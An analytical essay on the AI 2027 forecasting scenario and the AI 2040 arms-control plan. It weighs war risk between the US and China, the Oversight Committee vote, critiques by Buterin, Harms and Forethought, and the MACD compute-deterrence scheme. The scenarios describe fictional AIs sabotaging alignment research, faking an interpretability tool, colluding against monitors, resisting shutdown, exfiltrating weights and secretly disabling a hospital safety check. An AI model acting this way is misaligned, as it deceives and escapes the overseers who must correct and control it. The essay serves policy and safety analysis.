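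Fearon's argument has a gap on political manipulation, where the scenarios are most alarming. Mueller lists four advantages that enthusiasts expect from AGI: irresistible offensive power, immunity from attack, explosive economic growth and the ability to manipulate a rival's politics. Fearon has answers to the first three. On the fourth, he considers it fanciful that AI could control a population's opinions, but concedes that he doesn't know what a country could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail its leaders. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Communist Party falls in 2030 to a bloodless coup that the American and Chinese AIs have planned for years. Nuclear weapons would be no use against such a coup, so a Chinese leader who believed it could happen would still have a motive for war, even if he knew that nobody could invade.

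### Whether uncertainty restrains or provokes

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have. She points to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the nuclear powers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Fast progress that rivals could observe might therefore be safer than slow progress in secret. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the speed itself is the danger. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, while an AI lead might open within weeks or months. A government that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might strike on incomplete information.

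Two other contributors to the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argue that leaders have less reason to take drastic action if nobody knows how large a lead is or how long it will last.

In the earlier example, China might also be unsure whether AGI will shift power at all. Waiting is worth 50 if it doesn't and 10 if it does, while fighting is worth 35, so China should fight only if it thinks the chance of a shift is above 37.5 percent. A government that thinks the chance is 20 percent waits because of its doubt, but one that thinks it is 60 percent attacks despite seeing a 40 percent chance that it is wrong. As with sabotage, a government that has time to wait can learn more first, so uncertainty is most likely to provoke a war when leaders think they are about to lose their last chance to act.

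Openness helps only if it reveals something reassuring. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders grow more frightened because their last spy accurately reports what Agent-3 can do and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would give governments time to get used to what they see. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better than people by the end of 2027. These different timelines explain much of their disagreement.

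*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND crisis exercise in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. The newsletter Import AI concludes from RAND's work on preventive attack that briefing leaders about powerful AI may make them more likely to use force.

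### Why *AI 2027* stays at peace

*AI 2027* gives China a strong motive for war. China expects to fall behind for good, its offers of a treaty fail, and in the slowdown ending it has already been preparing to invade Taiwan. The story also contains two good reasons for restraint: a war could turn nuclear, and a blockade would do little to help so late. China doesn't act on its threat, but the story never explains how Beijing weighs these reasons.

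The team's method is part of the explanation. A writer who asks at each point what is most likely to happen next will leave out war even if the total risk is high. If the story has four dangerous moments, each with a 15 percent chance of war, peace is much more likely each time, but the chance of getting through all four is only about 52 percent (0.85⁴). A few of the project's tabletop exercises end in a world war, which suggests that the risk is real but not overwhelming.

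Peace in the racing ending deserves more weight as a forecast than peace in the slowdown ending, because the slowdown ending had to turn out well and so could not include a ruinous war.

In both endings, the danger of war recedes only when the American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a jointly designed successor that will enforce their treaty. The successor is a technical answer to Fearon's problem because it can bind both sides in a way that governments can't. In the slowdown ending, the two sides don't agree to it until July 2028, seven months after China considered going to war. The premises don't guarantee that China would wait that long, so peace during those months is largely the authors' choice.

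## The vote in AI 2027 and its two endings

Both endings of *AI 2027* begin with the Oversight Committee's vote in October 2027 on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The vote is 6–4 in both endings but with opposite results, so two members changing sides would turn one ending into the other.

### What the committee knows

By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing research at about 50 times human speed, and OpenBrain's staff can barely follow their work. Agent-4's training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but rewarded honesty only where someone could check the answer. As a result, its goals are to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It cares about people's wishes roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. The narration states this directly, but the committee has only indirect evidence of it.

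Agent-3, the previous model, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and finds that they get better at some alignment research. This would make sense if Agent-4 were normally using some of its ability to sabotage that research. Probes, tools that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, also suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and takeover while doing unrelated work. In separate experiments with other models, OpenBrain's safety team has found that its methods would probably fail to detect or remove such scheming. But probes raise false alarms, noise can have odd effects, and the experiments with other models don't show that Agent-4 is scheming.

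The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. After someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments, including China's, demand a pause. Less worried researchers answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes a compromise in which the company adds safety training and monitoring but continues at almost full speed.

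Inconclusive evidence can still be a good reason to stop. Suppose a committee member first thought there was a 30 percent chance that Agent-4 was misaligned. Suppose also that such warning signs would appear in 90 percent of cases where a model was misaligned and in 30 percent of cases where it wasn't. The chance of misalignment is now

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.56

The member still has no proof, but should think it more likely than not that the company's most powerful AI is working against it.

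The argument about China is also weaker than it looks. DeepCent trained its AI from the stolen Agent-2 and has less safety expertise than OpenBrain, so if China took the lead, the leading AI would probably still be misaligned. This makes winning the race less valuable, but it also means an American pause alone wouldn't make the world safe. Both governments would have to stop, which OpenBrain's less worried staff consider unlikely.

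The vote also depends on somebody noticing the problem, since without the memo the committee would have had little reason to vote. In its notes, *AI 2027* calls it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, because it is already somewhat superhuman at AI research.

### The race ending

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain edits its written rules for Agent-4 and retrains it a little. The warning signs disappear, but the model is still misaligned. Agent-4's main task is to design its successor, Agent-5, so it faces OpenBrain's problem of building a more capable AI that shares its maker's goals. The problem is easier for Agent-4, partly because it can embed copies of itself in the new system. It gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, without trying to settle exactly what its own goals are.

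By November, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 are at work. OpenBrain uses its older models as monitors, but Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, while Agent-2 does most of the checking and is far too weak. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which passes every test and then reports that those thoughts are harmless. The model wins over the committee and the government by ordinary lobbying, with excellent advice, useful products and traded favours. AI 2027 deliberately leaves out any power to hypnotise people, because even a superintelligence might not have one.

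DeepCent is now three months behind. China's leader offers concessions in exchange for a pause, partly because his safety researchers have frightened him about misalignment. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. *AI 2027* describes the next month, December 2027, as probably the last in which people could have kept control. Agent-5 might already be able to carry out a coup, but it waits because people could still switch it off.

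In 2028 Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons and prepare a nuclear first strike. China's AI, DeepCent-2, tells Beijing the same about the United States. American generals drop their objections to taking people out of military decisions, and by the end of the year the new factories produce a million robots a month. Both governments are arming on the advice of their AIs, which have already agreed to support each other against humans.

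In 2029 the AIs propose a public peace in which both countries will replace their systems with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want America and China to flourish, but it serves the two misaligned AIs. It waits until its robots and factories need the land where people live, and in mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. The weapons spread quietly until a chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill the survivors.

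### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, so they have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can read. The company brings in several dozen outside researchers, giving it five times as many experts as before. The researchers isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its research. Unable to coordinate their answers, the versions contradict each other. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read an AI's internal reasoning, and had hidden this so that it could secretly make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

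The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in written English that people can check. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but it can't plot without someone reading its plans. Hundreds of researchers use it to test training methods, comparing the behaviour they wanted with the reasoning they can read. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is transparent and aligned.

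Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so the slowdown has set OpenBrain back three months, enough to lose its two-month lead. But OpenBrain has taken over most of its American competitors' computing power and now has five times as much as DeepCent. Talks with China in December produce no agreement. By February OpenBrain is ahead again, with a research multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150.

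China's government suspects that its AI is misaligned but fears falling further behind, so it chooses a quick alignment method that seems to reduce performance only slightly. The method fails. The American president asks Safer-3 for advice and hears three options: hold back and let China win, race to defeat China, or make a deal. He chooses "We win, they lose", a slogan AI 2027 took from the investor Marc Andreessen.

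Safer-4, a superintelligence, follows in April. AIs have written most of the argument that it is safe, and some researchers beg for more time to check. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. In June American diplomats warn the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer tests. The Chinese run the tests and find nothing, perhaps because DeepCent-2 controls security in the data centres where the tests are run.

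In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China, and offers to betray its government. Under the deal, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and freedom to act as it chooses on Earth, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest of space. They also write a public peace treaty, and Consensus-1 will enforce both the treaty and the secret deal. Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. The Communist Party falls two years later, and countries join a federal world government that uses the United Nations' name.

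### What separates the endings and what they share

In AI 2027, slowing down delays OpenBrain's superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. During those months, OpenBrain has to solve alignment, which means learning how to give an AI the goals it intends. This matters as much as the vote, because a committee that voted to slow down and then failed at alignment would reach much the same disaster a little later. If catching Agent-4, voting to slow down and solving alignment in time each had a 50 percent chance, the good ending would have a one in eight chance.

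| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| America's superintelligence | Agent-5, which serves Agent-4 | Safer-4, which follows its American overseers |
| China's superintelligence | DeepCent-2, misaligned | DeepCent-2, misaligned |
| Early agreement with China | The president refuses a pause | Talks fail |
| The AIs' bargain | Two misaligned AIs share the future | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 share it |
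| Result | Human extinction in 2030 | American-led world government in 2030 |

In AI 2027, China's AI is misaligned in both endings, while the American AI is misaligned in only one. The vote determines whether an aligned or a misaligned AI represents the United States when the two countries' AIs negotiate, but Chinese leaders lose power either way. They ask for a pause beforehand, and Washington either refuses or can't agree on terms, even though an early deal would have helped both governments.

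Consensus-1, an AI that the two countries design together, addresses Fearon's problem that a stronger state can later break its promises, without requiring either government to trust the other. The two countries replace their chips at the same pace with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. If one side backs out when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight that 30 percent of its own machines as well as all of the other country's. Later in the replacement, most of its machines would help find any data centre it had hidden.

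But both governments have to trust the AIs that designed Consensus-1, because human leaders can't tell whether it will enforce the treaty they read or a bargain they never saw. It deceives both governments in the race ending and only China's in the slowdown ending, where the White House knows about the deception and signs anyway. A Chinese official who had read AI 2027 would have good reason to reject any treaty that American and Chinese AIs proposed to enforce themselves.

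Even the good ending leaves power with a small group. By November 2027 the enlarged Oversight Committee consists of five to ten technology executives and as many officials, including the president. Some members think about seizing control, for instance by training the AI to be secretly loyal to them. They hold back partly out of conscience and partly for fear of betrayal. The researchers can also now detect hidden loyalties by reading the AI's thoughts, and committee members can see each other's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly plot with its help.

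Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about *AI 2040*, sum up the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. That is slightly too harsh on the second ending, because *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee eventually hands control to Congress and then to the public, or uses the AI to end democracy. The public would have little say in the choice unless some committee members took its side.

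### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, accepts the scenario's speed for the sake of argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), but disputes the last step, in which one AI kills everyone. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Since the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, he thinks people should also have much better protection against germs, hackers and manipulation.

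His most detailed example is the biological attack. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could reduce the spread of airborne disease fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together they would reduce it by

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases, infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would cut that to one or fewer, and outbreaks would stop growing. Sensors that could recognise unknown viruses would also make it hard to infect whole cities unnoticed. The figures are guesses, and they assume that nearly everyone has the protection and no attacker designs a weapon to get around it.

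Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If software developers had very capable AI, they could find the flaws in critical programs before releasing them, so defence would eventually have the advantage. People could use a personal AI, loyal to them, to spot manipulation. He thinks that on a short timeline it might be enough for politicians, officials and some company staff to have one.

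He doesn't claim humans would win such a war easily. If an AI already had a comfortable position, a good chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it. He admits his biological measures don't cover tiny killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), though he thinks neither would give an AI such a sudden and complete victory. His defences also depend on local security forces that Consensus-1 doesn't control, on systems it can't hack all at once, and on people who still want to defend themselves.

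Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that reality would probably be messier than a clean biological strike, and that a rival with an aligned superintelligence could block any one method of attack. But no such rival exists in the race ending, where he imagines that the leading companies have bought, merged with or crushed their competitors by 2028. Misaligned AIs and their derivatives would develop nearly all new technology, and could quietly neglect any that might stop them. Secure computers alone wouldn't save a country like France, because it would also have to defeat the robot armies built in America and China.

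Tom Davidson, who studies AI at Forethought, suggested in the same discussion that OpenBrain might catch this neglect by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and comparing the answer with a list made by human experts. If the AI missed good ideas, the company would have evidence of sabotage and could train against it. Kokotajlo doubts that the staff would agree on what the omissions meant, since a company can always point to other worthy projects it is funding. He accepts that the method might help if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI, but in his story the leaders trust it.

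The dispute then shifts from germs and software to how many leading AIs there are and whether any are aligned. Kokotajlo says he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one would still need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson replies that a defender six months behind might still have time, since an AI would need years to take over the physical world.

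Lukas Finnveden, another participant, argues that misaligned superintelligences would have the motive and ability to cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson responds that one of them could do better by exposing the others to humans in exchange for a promised reward, and that human courts and laws would make that promise more believable. Finnveden thinks people probably wouldn't offer enough, and might become unable to tell which AI was telling the truth. Having many AIs therefore helps most while people can still check what the AIs tell them.

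Despite their disagreement, Kokotajlo and Buterin both reject the idea that the only safe plan is to build one dominant AI and make sure it wins. Buterin fears that nobody could resist such an AI if it turned out to be misaligned, and he wants defensive technology and treaties on advanced hardware. Kokotajlo wants international control of AGI development. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative story in which the defences appear in time, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds them before the misaligned AIs can interfere.

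### How much luck the slowdown needs

Max Harms of MIRI considers the race ending the only realistic one. He writes in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and is an exercise in hope. That ending does require Safer-1's written reasoning to reflect its real thinking and Agent-4 to accept its own shutdown. Researchers also have to find, within about three months, a training method that instils the right goals and keeps working for later models whose thoughts humans can't read.

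The team largely concedes the point. *AI 2027* says the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". The team calls the ending its best guess at how people might muddle through with luck, rude awakenings, hard technical work and decent people winning power struggles. It thinks voting to slow down is better than voting to race, but doesn't endorse many of the later choices in either ending.

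AI 2027 also says that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending. A note adds that most companies arguably have something closer to the race ending in mind, except that they expect their AIs to be aligned from the start. Based on private conversations, the team believes that most people at the leading companies don't think they will need to slow down.

In this ending, OpenBrain also rejoins the race against China after about three months. Buterin objects that survival would then depend indefinitely on one superintelligence staying aligned, with no clear way to undo that dependence. For a country that won this way, the dependence would be a larger problem than China had been.

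The team's later recommendation, the deal in *AI 2040*, is meant to end the race instead. It also depends on much more openness than there is in *AI 2027*, where the public learns about Agent-4 from a leak. Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that AI companies should be transparent about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

### Three American companies a month apart

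Some readers objected to the scenario's single leading American company before Buterin did. Harms argues in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the top American companies are closely matched and will probably stay that way, partly because researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Another reply, *AI 2027 Response*, adds that the other companies' political influence would make nationalisation harder.

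*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant from AI Futures Project in early 2026, gives OpenBrain two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind. It also changes Agent-4's behaviour. Kokotajlo admits in his comments that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the original slowdown ending, and thinks it would more likely resist. The earlier notes to *AI 2027* described escape as possible but less likely, because the AI would risk discovery for little gain.

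Competition pushes the companies to release powerful models earlier. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software to make it run faster, and four patients die. The model knew about the danger and didn't mention it. The deaths alarm the public and the government months before the Agent-4 memo leaks, and NeuroMorph raises safety's share of its computing power from 4 to 9 percent. Elaris keeps its models' reasoning readable for longer than its rivals do, and then uses NeuroMorph's research to build an aligned AI, Elara-3.

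Agent-4 expects trouble and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. At DeepCent, the copy allies with the Chinese AI, which learns enough from it to put China ahead. In Washington, the president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other for misalignment. The results are unclear because Agent-4 has altered its records, but the government concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and shuts it down. By then it has copied itself elsewhere. It publishes its own weights and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen accept, including those of Russia, India and Brazil.

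The United States merges OpenBrain into Elaris and narrowly regains the lead. In December 2027 Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. The two misaligned AIs have been worsening these tensions, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, so they offer Elara-3 a deal in which China's AI gets half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House, which accepts the deal.

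Consensus-1 again enforces both a public treaty and the secret bargain. The chips it needs take nearly a year to make, so at first governments switch off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. China's government eventually falls, as in the original slowdown, and the United States leads a world government.

The variant gives Buterin part of what he asked for. With more companies near the front, one of them builds an aligned AI, and America's computing power lets that AI catch up. But the misaligned AIs also form the alliance that Finnveden feared, and people lose three-quarters of space to it. The variant's writer is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team and assumed it was slightly easier, so the story can't show that competition alone would produce an aligned AI. Competition also makes each company more afraid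 to slow down.

The writer tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but both had problems. Its return may reflect how such AIs would bargain or, as the writer admits after borrowing the idea from *AI 2027*, simply a lack of imagination. The writer also thought it plausible that the deal would collapse into world war, but chose the version in which the deal holds, largely because that was easier to model.

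## Agreements to slow down, from AI 2027's failed talks to AI 2040

In both endings of *AI 2027*, people fail to negotiate a slowdown, and the United States and China make peace only after their AIs write the terms. *AI 2040* instead sets the agreement in 2029, when people can still write and check it themselves.

### Deals in the earlier texts

Aschenbrenner thought an agreement between closely matched rivals would be too unstable to rely on. Either side could break it by starting an intelligence explosion, and each would fear that the other was about to. He wanted the United States to build a comfortable lead first, then offer terms from a dominant position.

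The diplomats in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending meet in December 2027, when the two countries are more evenly matched, and consider several ways to check that both have slowed down, but the governments choose none of them. Spies and satellites can find data centres but can rarely reveal what the chips are computing. It is easier to confirm that chips are switched off, because an idle data centre uses little power, but that would also stop ordinary AI services, and either side could switch its chips back on. Monitoring hardware could allow some uses and block others, but somebody has to design and install it first. AI lie detectors would help only if both governments trusted the AI behind them, and OpenBrain has just caught Agent-4 deceiving the company's staff.

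The talks in *AI 2027* also start too late. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the monitoring technology in *AI 2040* would take one or two years to prepare. If diplomats ordered it in December 2027, it would be ready in December 2028 at the earliest, eight months after OpenBrain finishes Safer-4.

### Why Washington and Beijing sign

In *AI 2040*, a series of alarming advances in the late 2020s convinces American officials that they are losing control. Alexander calls these "Mythos moments", after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Analysts keep warning that if the United States slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together.

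China accepts partly because it has similar worries about the speed of change, social disruption and extinction, and partly because it is losing and prefers an enforced tie to the result it expects. The second motive is convincing only if Chinese leaders think being some months behind is dangerous, and there is little sign yet that they do. One of the scenario's writers conceded to a critic that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but added that Washington would then have more.

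In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce, Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the US–Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two countries had been almost enemies, and Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, but their staffs still planned the war together. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than leaders who sign a treaty and go home.

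### Counting and moving the chips

The agreement relies on controlling chips because so few companies can make them. Nvidia and Huawei design them, and a few manufacturers, such as TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC, produce them. In the scenario, the two governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check that they comply. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and officials trace the rest through sales records. The team estimates that officials could find 98.5 percent. The chips then go to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

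The system has to work even if both sides try to cheat. If China had 8 percent of the world's compute before the deal and hid 1.5 percent of its chips, its secret project would start with about 0.12 percent of world compute. The team calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion that gave China a decisive advantage.

The timetable is less plausible than the arithmetic. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. In the scenario, immature prototypes become a worldwide system in about three years.

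### From a training pause to superintelligence

Once the two countries have declared their chips, they stop training new models. According to hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, inspectors would probably check that data centres run only existing models, which is simpler than judging which kinds of training are safe. After a long negotiation, training resumes under a rule of total research transparency. Companies have to publish their algorithms and training methods, but customers' conversations stay private.

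Kokotajlo argues that this openness would let safety researchers learn from each other's work and let outsiders see what values a company was putting into its AIs. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, so no single company or government would control the only army of expert AIs. Openness would matter less if one company could still race ahead, so the two governments also cap how capable models may be. From the early 2030s, they raise the cap at the same rate in both countries.

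In the mid-2030s the countries pause again, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. AI 2040 doesn't assume that these AIs are trustworthy, and relies on confining them in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, and AIs from rival companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. People also prepare to bargain with any AI that escapes, instead of treating it purely as an enemy. These measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so the countries use the pause to have the confined AIs work on alignment.

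Even this slowdown includes a faster economic boom than any in history. Rodriguez and Cox report growth of about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by 2036–37. Buteau, who wrote a summary of the plan, explains that governments auction permits for new compute and robots and use the money to pay every citizen a dividend. The countries agree to limit growth because unequal growth could restart the arms race. Alexander gives the example of an America growing at 150 percent a year and a China growing at 100 percent. If they start out equal, then after ten years the American economy is

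(2.5 / 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

times as large as the Chinese one. In the scenario, the two powers allow growth driven by AI only in special zones that everyone can monitor.

Around 2040, when people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs control of a few critical powers, including nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but the AIs can block a coup or an unprovoked launch. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says the team chose that date partly for the story, and he thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long to be sure.

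Delaying the handover carries risks. Arms control agreements tend to break down. Russia, for example, suspended New START, its last nuclear treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Delay also gives hidden projects more time to advance, and better chips and algorithms eventually let small laboratories train dangerous models. The team therefore wants to finish within a decade or two.

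### The plans the team rejected

*AI 2040* compares its proposal, Plan A, with four other American strategies.

| Plan | What the United States does | Why the team prefers Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| B | Slows China down, by sabotage if necessary, and uses the time for safety | It gains less time than a deal and keeps the race going |
| C | Slows down alone, as far as its lead allows | The lead is too short, and the leader probably won't use it |
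| D | Races ahead | People probably lose control, or a few of them gain all the power |
| S | Seeks a halt to all progress towards superintelligence | The halt would eventually collapse or someone would cheat |

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues against Plans B and C mainly on the grounds that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. His team would fall back on Plan B only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless.

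The team thinks its own plan is unlikely. Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance, while Rodriguez and Cox give a range of 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. Timewell, a Japanese company that reviewed the scenario for business readers, reports that the authors consider Plan D the most likely, at 25 to 50 percent. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A. He calls this playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative is worse.

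### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

Friedman notes that the team itself puts the chance of the deal breaking down or badly weakening in its first decade at about 48 percent. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 6 percent a year, and a deal signed in 2029 would have a roughly even chance of surviving to 2040. What happens after a collapse therefore matters almost as much as the deal itself.

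A collapse could leave the world in more danger than if nobody had signed. In the scenario, companies stop pushing software towards an intelligence explosion around 2030 but keep building chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The team estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The speed-up is therefore

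5² = 25 times by 2033

5⁴ = 625 times by 2040

An intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also have published algorithms that the two governments considered too dangerous to use, and anyone breaking the agreement could switch to them at once. In *AI 2027*, a two-month lead is enough to frighten governments, but in this scenario a project started in secret could finish before its rivals had agreed on what was happening.

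The team's answer is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, or MACD:

1. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada, within America's.
2. The chips keep running only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the rival power.
3. If China detects that the United States has broken the deal, it stops sending the messages and destroys the American data centres. The United States can do the same to China.
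4. Both countries lose the compute they have built since the deal and fall back on a protected reserve about as large as what they had before it.

Kokotajlo says the aim is to return to the situation before the deal, so that nobody can start a new race with ten or a hundred times as many chips. Unlike the MAIM deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the arrangement has each government deliberately make its data centres easy for its rival to disable.

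### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Forethought doubts that a government could detect cheating and destroy the data centres quickly enough. A delay of a few days might be too long, and a cheating country could copy its model weights elsewhere before losing its chips. It could also secretly disable the shutdown mechanism or fly in troops to defend the sites. Banning American forces from the area around American data centres, and Chinese forces from the area around Chinese ones, would help. But a third power makes the scheme harder. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe could cheat together.

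Forethought worries most about whether a government would choose to act. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it knows the other will retaliate. If China caught the United States cheating, fear of retaliation would also discourage China from destroying American data centres, since it would lose its own. To stop a cheat from quickly rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

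Suppose a government rates the harm of losing control of AI at 100 and the harm of losing most of its economy at 40. It should carry out the threat only if doing so would cut the chance of losing control by more than 40 percentage points. A leader who puts that chance at 30 percent would never do it, and a rival who knew this could cheat. MACD therefore works only while both governments remain deeply afraid of misaligned AI, and over ten years a new president may not share that fear. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems launch the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies.

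Carrying out the threat would hurt China more than the United States. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent, but the United States holds 80 percent of the protected reserves and China holds 8 percent. The American advantage would therefore grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1. This would give China an extra reason not to act against American cheating, and it might tempt an American president to use a minor violation as an excuse to carry out the threat.

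Forethought leans towards the opposite of Plan A. Governments would freeze chip production and let software improve slowly. This would leave less computing power to drive rapid AI progress. Governments could still add chips later if the software became hard to align, whereas destroying chips already built would be much harder. But more capable software on fewer chips might reason in a form people can't read, while larger models could keep writing out their thoughts. Better algorithms can also leak to secret projects, unlike data centres. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer and thinks the team isn't either.

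### Who decides, and who would sign

Another critic complains that *AI 2040* explains how each government can watch and cripple the other, but not how the two would settle a disagreement. In one episode, countries ban a training practice because most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, has formal procedures for trade disputes. Governments might also threaten to cripple each other for reasons unrelated to AI. The warning signs would be less clear than missiles on radar, because AI experts would argue over whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

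One of the writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to specify and would welcome a better design. The writer also thinks openness and MACD would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. That may be true once the deal exists, but it is less useful to a leader deciding whether to sign, because the danger from AI is uncertain and putting the economy at a rival's mercy is a definite drawback.

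Friedman's main objection is that a shared danger doesn't settle how to divide power. China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Forethought similarly worries that if the deal collapsed and neither side carried out MACD, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today. But Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the danger from AI more than it increases the danger of Chinese dominance.

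Friedman also thinks the scenario credits each country with the other's strengths. In it, the United States can suddenly direct its industry as China does, and China can open itself to independent audits. In reality, Congress, the courts and the companies could all obstruct an American president, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries in the chip supply chain would demand concessions. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a government that alarmed wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, a possibility the reader thought the scenario had left out.

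MACD could also tempt a government to strike first. Data centres on foreign soil are exposed, unlike nuclear submarines, which can survive an attack and retaliate. A government that thought it was about to lose them might try to seize them, or hit its rival's first. Friedman would start with limited inspections, crisis hotlines and joint tests for specific dangers, with some relief from export controls in return. These steps would be easier to agree on, but they would do little to slow an intelligence explosion that began within a few years.

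Kokotajlo has since moved partly towards this gradual approach. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects an American slowdown to slow China as well, because much of China's progress builds on American work.

### The case for a full halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt AI advances. The *AI 2040* team links to this draft from MIRI as an example of Plan S. The agreement would cap the number of operations used to train a model, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using today's useful AI. The halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

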